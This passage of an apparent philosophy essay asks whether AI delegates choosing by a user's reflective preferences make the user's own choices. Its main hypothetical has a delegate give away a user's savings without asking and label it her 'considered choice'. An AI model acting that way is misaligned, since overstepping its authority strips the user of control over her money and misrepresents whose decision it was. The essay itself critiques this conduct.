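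Studies of actual voting report higher accuracy. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) predicted about 85% of individual Americans' votes correctly across three presidential elections, but there were only two candidates and the models were given each voter's ideology. Gudiño-Rosero tested older models on 267 Brazilians choosing between pairs of policy proposals, and the better models were right about 69% to 77% of the time. Those models predicted the choices of people outside their training data from facts such as age and political leaning, so the results show how well a model can predict the choices of people like Lena, but not how well it could predict hers after learning from her.

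### What the errors mean for Lena

If Lena's delegate were right 73% of the time, it would get five or six votes wrong in a year with twenty motions, and she wouldn't know which. She therefore couldn't defend a particular vote to her neighbours by saying "it's what I would have done" until she had looked at the motion. Once she had, she could tell them what she thought of it, which would be a better answer.

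Some of the mismatches would come from Lena's wavering. People in Park and colleagues' study changed about one answer in five within two weeks, so Lena may not always have a settled view for the delegate to copy. If her vote would have depended on the day, the delegate has decided something that she had left open.

The delegate is also likely to make its errors where Lena would mind them most. If it relies on average preferences, it will predict her vote well when she agrees with everybody else, but badly when she would have been the only dissenter. Even its correct votes may have little to do with her. If it voted to fell the tree because most tenants like bike racks, it matched her choice partly by luck, and its vote doesn't depend on her values as the perfect delegate's would.

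Lena is responsible for handing over the vote whether the delegate is right 73% or 99% of the time. The error rate mainly affects whether handing it over was careless. Delegating is a reasonable risk for a motion about the colour of the bins but a poor one for a motion that could make somebody's flat unbearable, especially when the delegate could have asked Lena. Since people's own earlier answers predict their later ones much better than a twin does, her answer to one question about the tree would probably have been a better guide to her vote than years of her messages.

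As with haggling, the company should tell her how well the delegate predicts her choices. An unexplained "85%" would mislead her, so the company should publish the plain percentage next to the score the delegate would get by always guessing the most common answer.

If many tenants use the same delegate, its errors could also bias the overall result. Qi and colleagues' models got about 85% of individual votes right, but their estimates of how some demographic groups had voted were off by 10 percentage points or more because the errors tended to go in the same direction. Asking the models repeatedly did not help. If ten of the thirty tenants used a delegate with a similar bias, it could swing a close vote away from the result they would have chosen themselves. Lena couldn't detect this pattern by checking her own vote, so the association would need to know which votes came from delegates.

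## Choices based on what the user would want on reflection

Even a perfectly accurate copying delegate would be little help to the man who wants to save money but buys gadgets late at night. An idealising delegate might help him, but it needs a way to correct his preferences. Philosophers have discussed corrected preferences since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874, mostly to explain what is good for a person. They rarely had to ask whether a choice based on such preferences would be the person's own, because nothing was going to make the choice automatically.

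An example from Loeb (1995), *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, shows why some theorists wanted to correct people's desires. Loeb imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a glass that he doesn't know contains poison. Someone who passed him the glass would be giving him what he wants, but not helping him.

### Full information, ideal advisers and extrapolated volition

The simplest procedure is to ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. In a well-known version from 1979, Richard Brandt counted only the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Brandt then measured utility by how far things satisfy the desires of a person's fully informed self.

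But a fully informed person has different needs from an ordinary one. In an example from a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self would already know, so she wouldn't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by identifying a person's good with what his fully informed self would want his actual self to want. Michael Smith later gave a similar account of reasons for action, based on what a person's fully informed and rational self would advise. Both accounts treat the ideal self as an adviser whose advice has to suit the person as she is.

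*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a superintelligent AI that would act for all of humankind, but it starts with one man, Fred, who asks for box A because he wrongly believes that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. For harder questions, the AI would have to extrapolate what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were.

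That last condition can change Fred's aims as well as his beliefs. Suppose he decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve. But he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

### Three uses for Lena's €3,000

Suppose Lena has saved €3,000 and is about to buy a cargo bike for €2,900. She has set her delegate to do what she would want on reflection.

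With full information, she would know that an older bike at €1,800 carries the same load and will last just as long if maintained, and she would know how to maintain it. So she would want the cheaper bike.

An ideal adviser might disagree. The fully informed Lena could keep the older bike running herself, but she knows that the actual Lena has never oiled a chain and would go back to driving after the second breakdown. She would advise the actual Lena to buy the €2,900 bike, which needs hardly any maintenance.

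A delegate that followed Lena's extrapolated volition might buy neither bike. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation could be expected to save several lives, and he would give it away if he imagined those lives more vividly. Lena has long wished she were more generous. If she became the person she would like to be, she might donate her savings and walk the children to nursery.

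Each procedure could also have given a different answer. Brandt's also requires vivid information, so it might have led to the donation. Extrapolation might have made Lena a more devoted parent instead of making her more generous to strangers, and then she would have bought the bike. Somebody has to settle these details of the procedure before the delegate can spend anything.

### The distance argument

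The donation seems less like Lena's own choice than the cheaper bike does. One argument for this is:

1. A choice that a delegate makes is its user's own only if it expresses the user's actual standpoint.
2. What the user would want on reflection may not express that standpoint, and is less likely to do so the more her views would have to change along the way.
3. So an idealising delegate's choice may not be the user's own, and is less likely to be so the more her views would have to change.

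Yudkowsky suggests measuring distance by how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a lot of education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

The cheaper bike is a short distance away, since a two-line message could persuade Lena. The donation is probably a medium distance away. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a case a long distance away, "galaxy Joe", a version of the writer with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. His only explanation is that the patterns are a bit like happiness. If Lena's delegate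 spent her savings on something like that, it would be absurd to tell her that she had chosen it.

The first premise is plausible only if a person's standpoint is more than her strongest current desire. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares two patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. They may be equally desperate to avoid it, but the Christian Scientist endorses her refusal, while the other patient would like to be rid of his fear. Enoch thinks that overriding the religious refusal is a kind of assault on the patient's self, and that overriding the fear is not, or is much less of one.

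Frankfurt's second-order volitions and Bratman's policies give somewhat different accounts of a person's standpoint, but on both, it can differ from what she most wants right now. A delegate that ignores the midnight gadget buyer's craving moves away from his present desire and closer to his standpoint, whereas one that copies him does the opposite. So in the distance argument, we should measure distance from the user's standpoint rather than from present desires, and by that measure a copying delegate will sometimes be further away than an idealising one.

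The premise is only about choices that a delegate makes, so it is no objection that people can choose to leave their old standpoint behind. A banker who enters a convent makes her own choice, even if it expresses almost nothing about her life so far, because she makes it herself. If software enrolled her because it had calculated that she would come to love the convent, she would have no act of her own to point to.

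### Correcting beliefs and changing aims

The second premise is weakest when the delegate corrects the user's false belief about how to achieve an aim. Suppose Lena picks out a bike without realizing its frame is cracked, and her delegate buys a sound one at the same price. Her aim was to carry two children safely, and the delegate has served it without any of her aims having to change.

People also want this kind of correction. They often ask themselves what they would think if they understood a situation better, and they are grateful to a friend who points out a flaw they missed. Most people's actual standpoint therefore includes a willingness to be corrected, and a corrected choice can express that standpoint better than the choice they were about to make. I think this is the best reply to the distance argument.

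In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might work out what a person would want on reflection. The AI would build an accurate model of how she makes decisions and separate her final values from her factual beliefs. It would then replace those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and run the model again. If she was about to drink bleach because she thought it was water, the corrected model would choose water.

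The difficulty is separating values from beliefs. *On the limits of idealized values* points out that people's final aims are not stored in one place in their heads, where a program could read them and hold them fixed while it corrected everything else. It lists eight cases that make idealisation attractive, and finds only one that is straightforwardly a mistake about means, in which Alfred wants to make his puppy happy but the "puppy" is an unconscious robot. Most of the others involve giving up an aim or settling a conflict between aims. For example, Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend.

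Some mistakes are about what an option would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Sobel is replying to Enoch, who had asked why anyone who thinks desires determine what is good for us should want to correct them. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel answers that we should trust informed desires because they are responses to what the option is really like. Similarly, someone who wants to know which ice cream she prefers might cleanse her palate between flavours.

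Sobel's answer supports telling Lena how the older bike rides, or even arranging a test ride, but not making her more generous, since a person can know exactly what a donation would achieve and still be selfish.

The same donation could therefore either correct a mistaken belief or change Lena's aims. If she has kept her money because she wrongly believes that charities waste it, better evidence would correct that belief. If she already knows that the money would save lives and still prefers the bike, the delegate has to imagine a Lena who cares about different things, or who weighs the same things differently. The second premise is much more plausible in that case.

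### Which ideal self?

Once the delegate starts changing Lena's aims, it has to decide which changed version of her to follow. The philosopher David Velleman raised a problem of this kind for Brandt in 1988. There are many accurate ways to present the same facts, and they can lead a person to want different things. Lena might read a table of malaria deaths, watch a film about one sick child, or watch a film of her own children laughing in the front of a cargo bike. Being fully informed doesn't determine which of these should affect her most.

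The order in which she learns things could matter too. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a hypothetical novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may regard it as brainwashing, although he would regard it as a revelation if he read it. We can't tell whether it is brainwashing by asking him afterwards, because successful brainwashing would also leave him satisfied.

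Sobel was himself a critic of full-information theories in 1994, and crazy88's post sets out four of his objections:

- A person's ideal selves at different times may give conflicting advice. Lena's might recommend the bike while her children are small and the donation once they have grown up.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one may spoil a person's judgement of the next. The ideal self would have to live each life, forget it, and finally remember them all. Remembering a life in this way may be quite unlike living it.
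- This process might drive the ideal self mad.
- The ideal self might find ordinary life so limited that it would think the actual person better off dead.

The post replies that an AI could simulate many versions of a person and let them vote and trade, as in a parliament. This deals with the conflicting advice and avoids the amnesia. But somebody still has to choose the members, and the post acknowledges that choosing them at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the person's possible lives would drive her mad.

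*Against utilitarianism* replies more generally that Sobel requires an ideal self that never makes mistakes, which no method of judging lives can offer. That is fair, and a shopping delegate doesn't need perfect knowledge of every life Lena could lead. The reply helps less if her ideal selves disagree and none of them is mistaken.

Sobel also argues, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations we idealise away help shape how we value things. Lena wants the bike partly because her mornings are short and she gets tired. An ideal self with unlimited energy might fully understand these reasons without being moved by them.

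### Whether Lena cares what her ideal self wants

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises two further objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. One is that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants. Suppose she has no empathy and freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser would need empathy to understand how this feels to them, and might then want her to be kinder. But she may be no more moved by this than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it.

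Rosati also doubts that a single adviser could compare very different lives. A life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness each suit a certain kind of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is puzzling but not impossible, and suggests a more modest standard, such as knowing everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This standard would also suit a delegate better, because Lena could in principle check the result.

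The objection about caring matters more for ownership. Sarch (2010) concludes that five arguments by Rosati for the view that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it all fail. If Sarch is right, a donation could be good for Lena even if she could never care about it. But it still wouldn't be her own choice, just as taking a vitamin wouldn't be her choice if her doctor had secretly put it in her coffee.

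Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests a better reply to Rosati, which is to treat a person's ideals as part of what motivates her now. Lena already wishes she were more generous, so a generous adviser would not be a complete stranger to her. But she has other wishes too, and it isn't obvious that this one should outweigh them just because it concerns the kind of person she wants to be. She may wish she were more generous the way she wishes she spoke Italian, without wanting anyone to spend her savings on it now.

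### Ulysses contracts

*On the limits of idealized values* concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell a person what to value "unless you choose to let them". Perhaps Lena made that choice when she turned on the setting.

People sometimes arrange for others to overrule them. In a *Ulysses contract*, a person gives instructions meant to hold even if she later objects. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might agree while she is well that doctors may treat her during a manic episode, whatever she says at the time. The gadget buyer who has his delegate block late-night purchases does something similar. When the delegate blocks a purchase, it carries out his own earlier decision, even if he isn't governing himself at that moment.

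Ulysses gave his sailors a specific order, to keep him tied to the mast. Lena's instruction, "Do what I would want on reflection", is much vaguer. It gives the delegate permission but, like "vote sensibly", leaves nearly the whole decision open. If the instruction fits either bike equally well, it can't make the donation Lena's own choice. She could do better by writing, "Give a fifth of whatever I save to a malaria charity, and don't let me talk you out of it at the last minute." A €600 donation would then be her own choice, even if she winced when the money went out.

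It would still be hard to tell when Lena is allowed to change her mind. The patient's contract has force because there is good reason to trust her judgement when she is well more than her judgement during an episode. If Lena has simply thought about giving and decided against it, there is no such reason to trust her earlier judgement over her present one. Holding her to last year's instruction would then favour her earlier view only because it came first.

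### Acting for the "real" Lena

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned about this kind of reasoning in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Someone who is convinced that he knows what other people's "real" selves want can ignore their actual wishes, and even oppress them, in the name of those selves. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good might sometimes be justified, but he objected to the claim that they have unknowingly willed it and so are not being coerced.

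If a delegate gave away Lena's savings and sent her a receipt headed "Your considered choice", it would be doing on a small scale what Berlin feared. The heading would also make it hard for her to complain, since the company could dismiss her objection as the opinion of her unreflective self.

Yudkowsky recognises the danger and says that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He adds that humans and genies need different precautions, so the rule is not aimed at software. But the first reason applies at least as strongly to present delegates. Digital twins are often wrong about what people would choose as they are now, which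 researchers can discover by asking those people. Researchers can't measure how often a delegate is wrong about the idealised Lena, because they have no way to ask her.

### When hypothetical consent matters

A defender of the delegate might say that Lena would have agreed to the donation if she had thought about it properly. Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to this kind of argument when criticizing John Rawls, who had justified principles of justice by saying that people would agree to them under fair conditions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker kind. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical agreement to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water if things had been different.

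A second objection is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for a choice. An unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to go on living, and that seems to be reason enough for a doctor to give it, without any appeal to consent.

Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. Suppose a second unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist, and that surviving would be equally good for both patients. Neither has agreed to the transfusion or refused it, yet giving it to the Christian Scientist seems worse. The doctor can see this without believing in Christian Science. It would also seem worse to give the transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness, who would refuse for different religious reasons, so the hypothetical refusal matters because it comes from a deep commitment, whatever that commitment is.

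Enoch explains this by dividing autonomy into *non-alienation*, which concerns whether a person's life fits her deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which concerns who gets to decide. If Enoch's daughter refuses to pass the salt because she is worried about his health, she doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, but how much salt he eats is still up to him, regardless of what he would have decided in other circumstances. Hypothetical consent can therefore help with non-alienation, but it can't replace an actual decision where sovereignty is at stake.

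What Lena does with her savings is up to her in the same way. Even if the donation fit her deepest commitments perfectly, the delegate would have taken the decision away from her.

Sometimes there is no time to ask. In another of Enoch's cases, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and the only person who could warn him doesn't speak his language. It may be permissible to hold him back, because he would surely agree if he understood. Similarly, suppose the delegate finds a crack in the frame ten minutes before an auction closes, while Lena is on a plane. It can reasonably withdraw her bid. But the charity will still accept her money tomorrow, so the delegate has no excuse for not asking her first.

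It is also not enough that Lena would say yes if her delegate asked. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Lena might likewise be delighted to donate if her delegate suggested it, but furious to find that it had donated her money without asking.

### Advising and acting

The ideal selves that Railton and Smith described only give advice, and the actual person still decides whether to take it. A delegate that acts on what its user would want on reflection does so without the user making that decision.

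In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help him could tell him to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B without a word, or secretly move the diamond into box A. Fred gets the diamond in every case, provided he takes the advice, but only the first two options let him choose the box because he knows what is in it.

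Lena's delegate could write to her, "The older bike carries the same load for €1,100 less, but you'd have to maintain it. You've also said you want to give more to charity." If she then picks one of the three options, the choice is hers, whichever procedure produced the suggestion. The disagreement between her possible ideal selves is also much less of a problem, because the delegate can report it without resolving it. The delegate can still manipulate her through its advice, for example by showing her the film about the sick child and leaving out the one about her own children.

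The delegate could also hold back a payment without spending the money on something else. Yudkowsky thinks a distant extrapolation should carry more weight as a warning than as an instruction. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecake we have. By the same reasoning, a moderate chance that Lena will regret the €2,900 bike might justify waiting until morning, while giving the money away would need far better evidence. The seller may find another buyer in the meantime, so Lena should be able to switch off the delay.

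Suppose Lena reads the message in the morning, thinks about the malaria charity, and still wants the €2,900 bike. Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. If the composer is away, correcting it may be a way of respecting her decision. If she is present and insists that it isn't a mistake, other people can argue with her, and may even want to change the score out of loyalty to her deeper commitments, but they can't plausibly say they are respecting her sovereignty. Similarly, if the delegate donates Lena's money after she has said no, it may be right about what she will wish in ten years, but it is overriding her choice to buy the bike.

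## Who answers for an idealising delegate

Suppose the delegate sends Lena's whole €3,000 to a malaria charity while she is asleep, without asking her, because it has worked out that she would approve on reflection. At breakfast she reads the receipt and an email from the charity thanking her for the donation. She objects, because she wanted the cargo bike and her sister had lent her €500 of the money to help buy it.

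Suppose too that the delegate is right that Lena would approve of the donation after a good deal of thought, but she hasn't done that thinking and wants her money back. This case is harder than one in which the delegate is wrong about her and the donation is just an expensive mistake.

### Four questions about one donation

Lena could have ended up with an idealising delegate in several ways. She may have asked for one by typing, "Do what I would want on reflection." She may have kept a default setting that the company described on the set-up screen. Or the company may have changed the software without telling her.

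| | She asked for it | She left a default on | She never knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the donation attributable to her? | Barely, though her request is | No | No |
| Must she justify it? | She must justify the request | She must explain leaving the setting on, if it was clear | No |
| May others blame or thank her? | A little of either, for asking | A little blame, if she ignored a clear warning | Neither |
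| Must she bear the cost? | Only if she clearly allowed gifts of this size | No | No |

The donation fits Lena's long-held wish to be more generous. But she also wants to get her children to nursery without a car, and the delegate gave the money away only because its procedure strengthened the first wish and not the second. We therefore learn little from the donation about what she values now. If she asked for idealisation, we learn more from that request, which suggests that she distrusts her first impulses, and perhaps that she is casual with her sister's money.

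Lena's sister can fairly ask why Lena gave software so much discretion over a loan, and may blame her for it. If Lena never knew about the idealisation, she has nothing to justify, but she still owes her sister €500 and should tell her what happened. The charity's thanks are misplaced in that case, because she gave nothing. They are slightly less misplaced if she made the request knowing it might cost her money, like someone who sets up a standing order to a charity and complains when the payment goes out.

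The default setting is harder to judge. Lena was careless if the company warned her on screen that the delegate might give her money away, but not if it promised only "smarter choices". The company also cannot assume that people who leave the setting alone agree with it. Spending a user's savings goes well beyond influencing her, and some people object even to influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted it to leave the decision to the human.

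The law about human representatives is unusually strict about gifts. In England and Wales, someone who manages another person's money under a lasting power of attorney generally may not give any of it away. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Giving gifts (web version)* sets out a narrow exception for gifts of reasonable value that mark a customary occasion, such as a birthday or Eid, and go to someone connected with the person or to a charity they "supported or might have supported". People who can still decide should normally make the gift themselves. They can narrow the attorney's power to make gifts but can't widen it. An attorney who breaks these rules may have to repay the money, according to Ashfords' *OPG’s updated guidance on gifts by attorneys*.

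These rules do not cover software, and they exist partly to protect people who can no longer check what others do with their money. Lena can check, so she should be free to authorise gifts. But it seems right to presume that she hasn't, because a gift is meant to leave her with nothing in return, while even a bad purchase leaves her with a bike. "Do what I would want on reflection" is too vague to cover giving away all her savings, so the company should refund her even if she typed it. The charity took the money in good faith, so it is less suitable than the company as a source of repayment.

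### One user's caution and many users' results

Lena also complains about how the delegate chose between two malaria programmes. The established one was certain to protect 100 children. The new one had an even chance of protecting 300 and otherwise would protect nobody. Lena would have picked the established programme, and many people would agree with her, but the delegate picked the new one because it would protect 150 children on average.

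Whether that was a mistake depends on whom the delegate represents. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent may stand in for the individual user who would otherwise have faced the choice, or for people who control many such agents at once, such as designers and regulators. Thoma's example is a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three, the same proportions as in Lena's case.

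Lena faces the choice once. The company, in effect, faces it for all its users. Suppose 100 of them have €3,000 each to give:

- If every delegate picks the established programme, the donations protect 10,000 children.
- If every delegate takes a separate gamble with the same odds, they protect 15,000 children on average. They do worse than the safe option only if 33 or fewer of the 100 gambles succeed, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

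So the safe option looks absurdly timid to the company. Thoma argues that neither side is inconsistent, because they face different decisions. The delegate still has to follow one of them, and a compromise would represent neither.

If Lena misunderstood the odds, the company can rightly say that she would accept the gamble on reflection, so there is no conflict. But Thoma argues that people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are even when they know the odds and value every life equally. If so, making Lena's ideal self indifferent to risk changes what she cares about, and a company that builds this indifference into everybody's ideal self replaces their point of view with its own.

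The delegate could try to find out how cautious Lena is. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two AI agents that chose between lotteries on a person's behalf. One had 13 of the person's earlier choices, and the other had instructions the person had written. About half the participants conveyed their preferences better through their choices and a quarter through their instructions, while the rest did equally well either way. So asking Lena to describe her attitude to risk may not be enough.

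The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that if the company doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, it should assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who finds the seat belts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, object that caution can also harm people, since an overcautious financial planner deprives a client of gains the client wanted to pursue. Their objection is fair when Buchak's rule is applied to investments, but it has little force here because the children lose almost nothing if the delegate waits until breakfast to ask.

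The calculation for 100 users also assumes that their gambles are independent. But copies of the same delegate may well all choose the same new programme, which would then succeed or fail for everyone at once. In that case, there would be an even chance that the 100 donations protect nobody, and the company would face Lena's gamble on a larger scale, with the same reason for caution.

Adding up results across users is also less appealing when they gamble with their own money. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100. If delegates took the bet once for each of 1,000 users, the average gain would be about $125 and an overall loss would be almost impossible. But about 500 users would each lose $750, and the group's gain would not compensate them. A company that wants to reason this way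 should either share out the winnings, so that everyone gets about $125, or get each user's agreement first.

### Whether the company has become the author

If the delegate had been designed to correct only Lena's factual beliefs, it would have used her savings to buy the cheaper bike. So the best explanation of why the money went to charity is the standard the company chose when it designed the procedure.

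The company may not have noticed that it was deciding anything. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), leading models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences determine what to do and when they don't. A delegate built on such a model may take an action its user never authorised and present it as her preference. Lena would then see the heading "Your considered choice" above a choice that her preferences had left open.

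The company can't be the author in Hobbes's sense, because it has no right to Lena's money that it could pass on to a delegate. In the ordinary sense, in which the author of a choice is whoever settled it, the company comes closer than Lena does, even if nobody there has heard of her. Similarly, a school that sends all its pupils' leftover lunch money to charity has decided what happens to each pupil's money, whether or not the head teacher knows their names.

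Thoma suggests that if designers do their best to follow users' considered values but give users no control over the result, users may bear less responsibility and the designers may bear most of it. Clatterbuck and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing two car crashes from 2016. By their account, the person in a Tesla had been told to supervise it and was ready to take over, so it could make sense to hold that person accountable. The person in Google's self-driving car could not supervise it, so at least part of the responsibility was Google's. Lena is like Google's passenger if she can't see or change the standard. If the company had let her choose between "correct my facts", "keep me to my budget" and "make me more generous", and she had chosen the last, a modest donation would be much more her own.

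An English court considered a gift of this kind in *G (TJ)*. Mrs G could no longer make decisions about her money, and the judge, Morgan (2010), had to decide whether it should go on supporting her adult daughter. Mrs G would never know about the payments, so she could take no pleasure in them. Morgan held that acting altruistically can still be in a person's interests, and ordered payments of £3,300 a month. According to *Re G (TJ) [2010] EWCOP 3005*, the wishes she would have had were decisive because nothing weighed against respecting them.

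What a person would have wanted can be a good reason to give her money away, but it doesn't make her the giver. The judge in an earlier case about a will had suggested that many people have an interest in being remembered for doing the right thing. Morgan thought this irrelevant, according to the summary *Re G(TJ)*, because the court, not Mrs G, was making the gift. Lena's case for disowning her donation is stronger still, because she can object. Another judge, whom Morgan quotes, counted the impotence, frustration and anger of an overruled adult as a harm to weigh against overruling them. Lena can feel all of that about her donation, while Mrs G could not feel it about the payments.

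Lena is still responsible for what she did herself. Thoma worries that designers and users cannot fairly share responsibility when a choice looks right only from one side. It would be unfair to blame Lena for a gamble that made sense only across many users, and unfair to blame designers for poor overall results if they had faithfully copied each user's caution. That is a good objection to dividing the blame for a single decision, but the company and Lena made separate decisions. The company can answer for the standard, and Lena for turning it on, if she did. Others who helped build the system may also have to answer.

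### Disowning the choice and keeping the benefit

Suppose the donation would reduce Lena's tax bill by €900. She tells the company that the donation was not her choice and demands a refund, then claims the tax relief. That is dishonest, because the relief is for people who gave, and she has just denied giving. She may either take the refund or accept the donation as her own and claim the relief, but not both.

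A person can sometimes disown a choice and still keep its benefits. Suppose the delegate had instead bought the €1,800 bike, which Lena had looked at and rejected. If she tries it, likes it and keeps it, she ratifies the purchase and has to pay for it. But she can still truthfully say that she would never have picked it, because enjoying the bike doesn't change who chose it.

Lena does nothing wrong if her colleagues hear about the donation and admire her for it. But she ought to tell them what happened, at least before she lets them put her in charge of the office charity drive.

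### Veto, explanation and reversal

A veto would give Lena the final decision if she had time to use it before the payment. If the delegate had written, "I'll send €3,000 to the charity at noon tomorrow unless you stop me," she would have stopped it. Enoch remarks that a dictatorship that happened to suit everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because its people would have no say. A veto would give Lena a say, but only over what the delegate proposes. Having a veto also wouldn't make a donation hers if she never saw the message. If she read and understood it but didn't stop the payment, the donation would be partly her own doing.

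An explanation would let her dispute the decision and tell her sister how it was made. To be useful, it has to show which parts of the decision came from her own wishes and which came from the company's standard. For example, the delegate might say that she had often written about wanting to give more, and that it then followed the company's procedure by considering what she would want after watching a film about a sick child. She could accept the first part and object to the film. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an AI agent could tell its user how likely that result had been and ask whether she wants more decisions like it. This gives her some control over the next donation, but not over the one already made.

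Reversing the donation would get her the €3,000 back, from the charity or the company. It wouldn't get her the bike if the seller had already sold it to someone else, and it wouldn't change the fact that the delegate hadn't consulted her. If she thought it over and let the donation stand, that would be her own choice, as it would be with a vote she could still change.

But she might also let the donation stand because she is embarrassed to ask for the money back. On Monday she could have decided not to give her savings to a malaria charity without anyone noticing. By Tuesday, refusing means taking €3,000 back from sick children, which plenty of people who would never have donated could not bring themselves to do.
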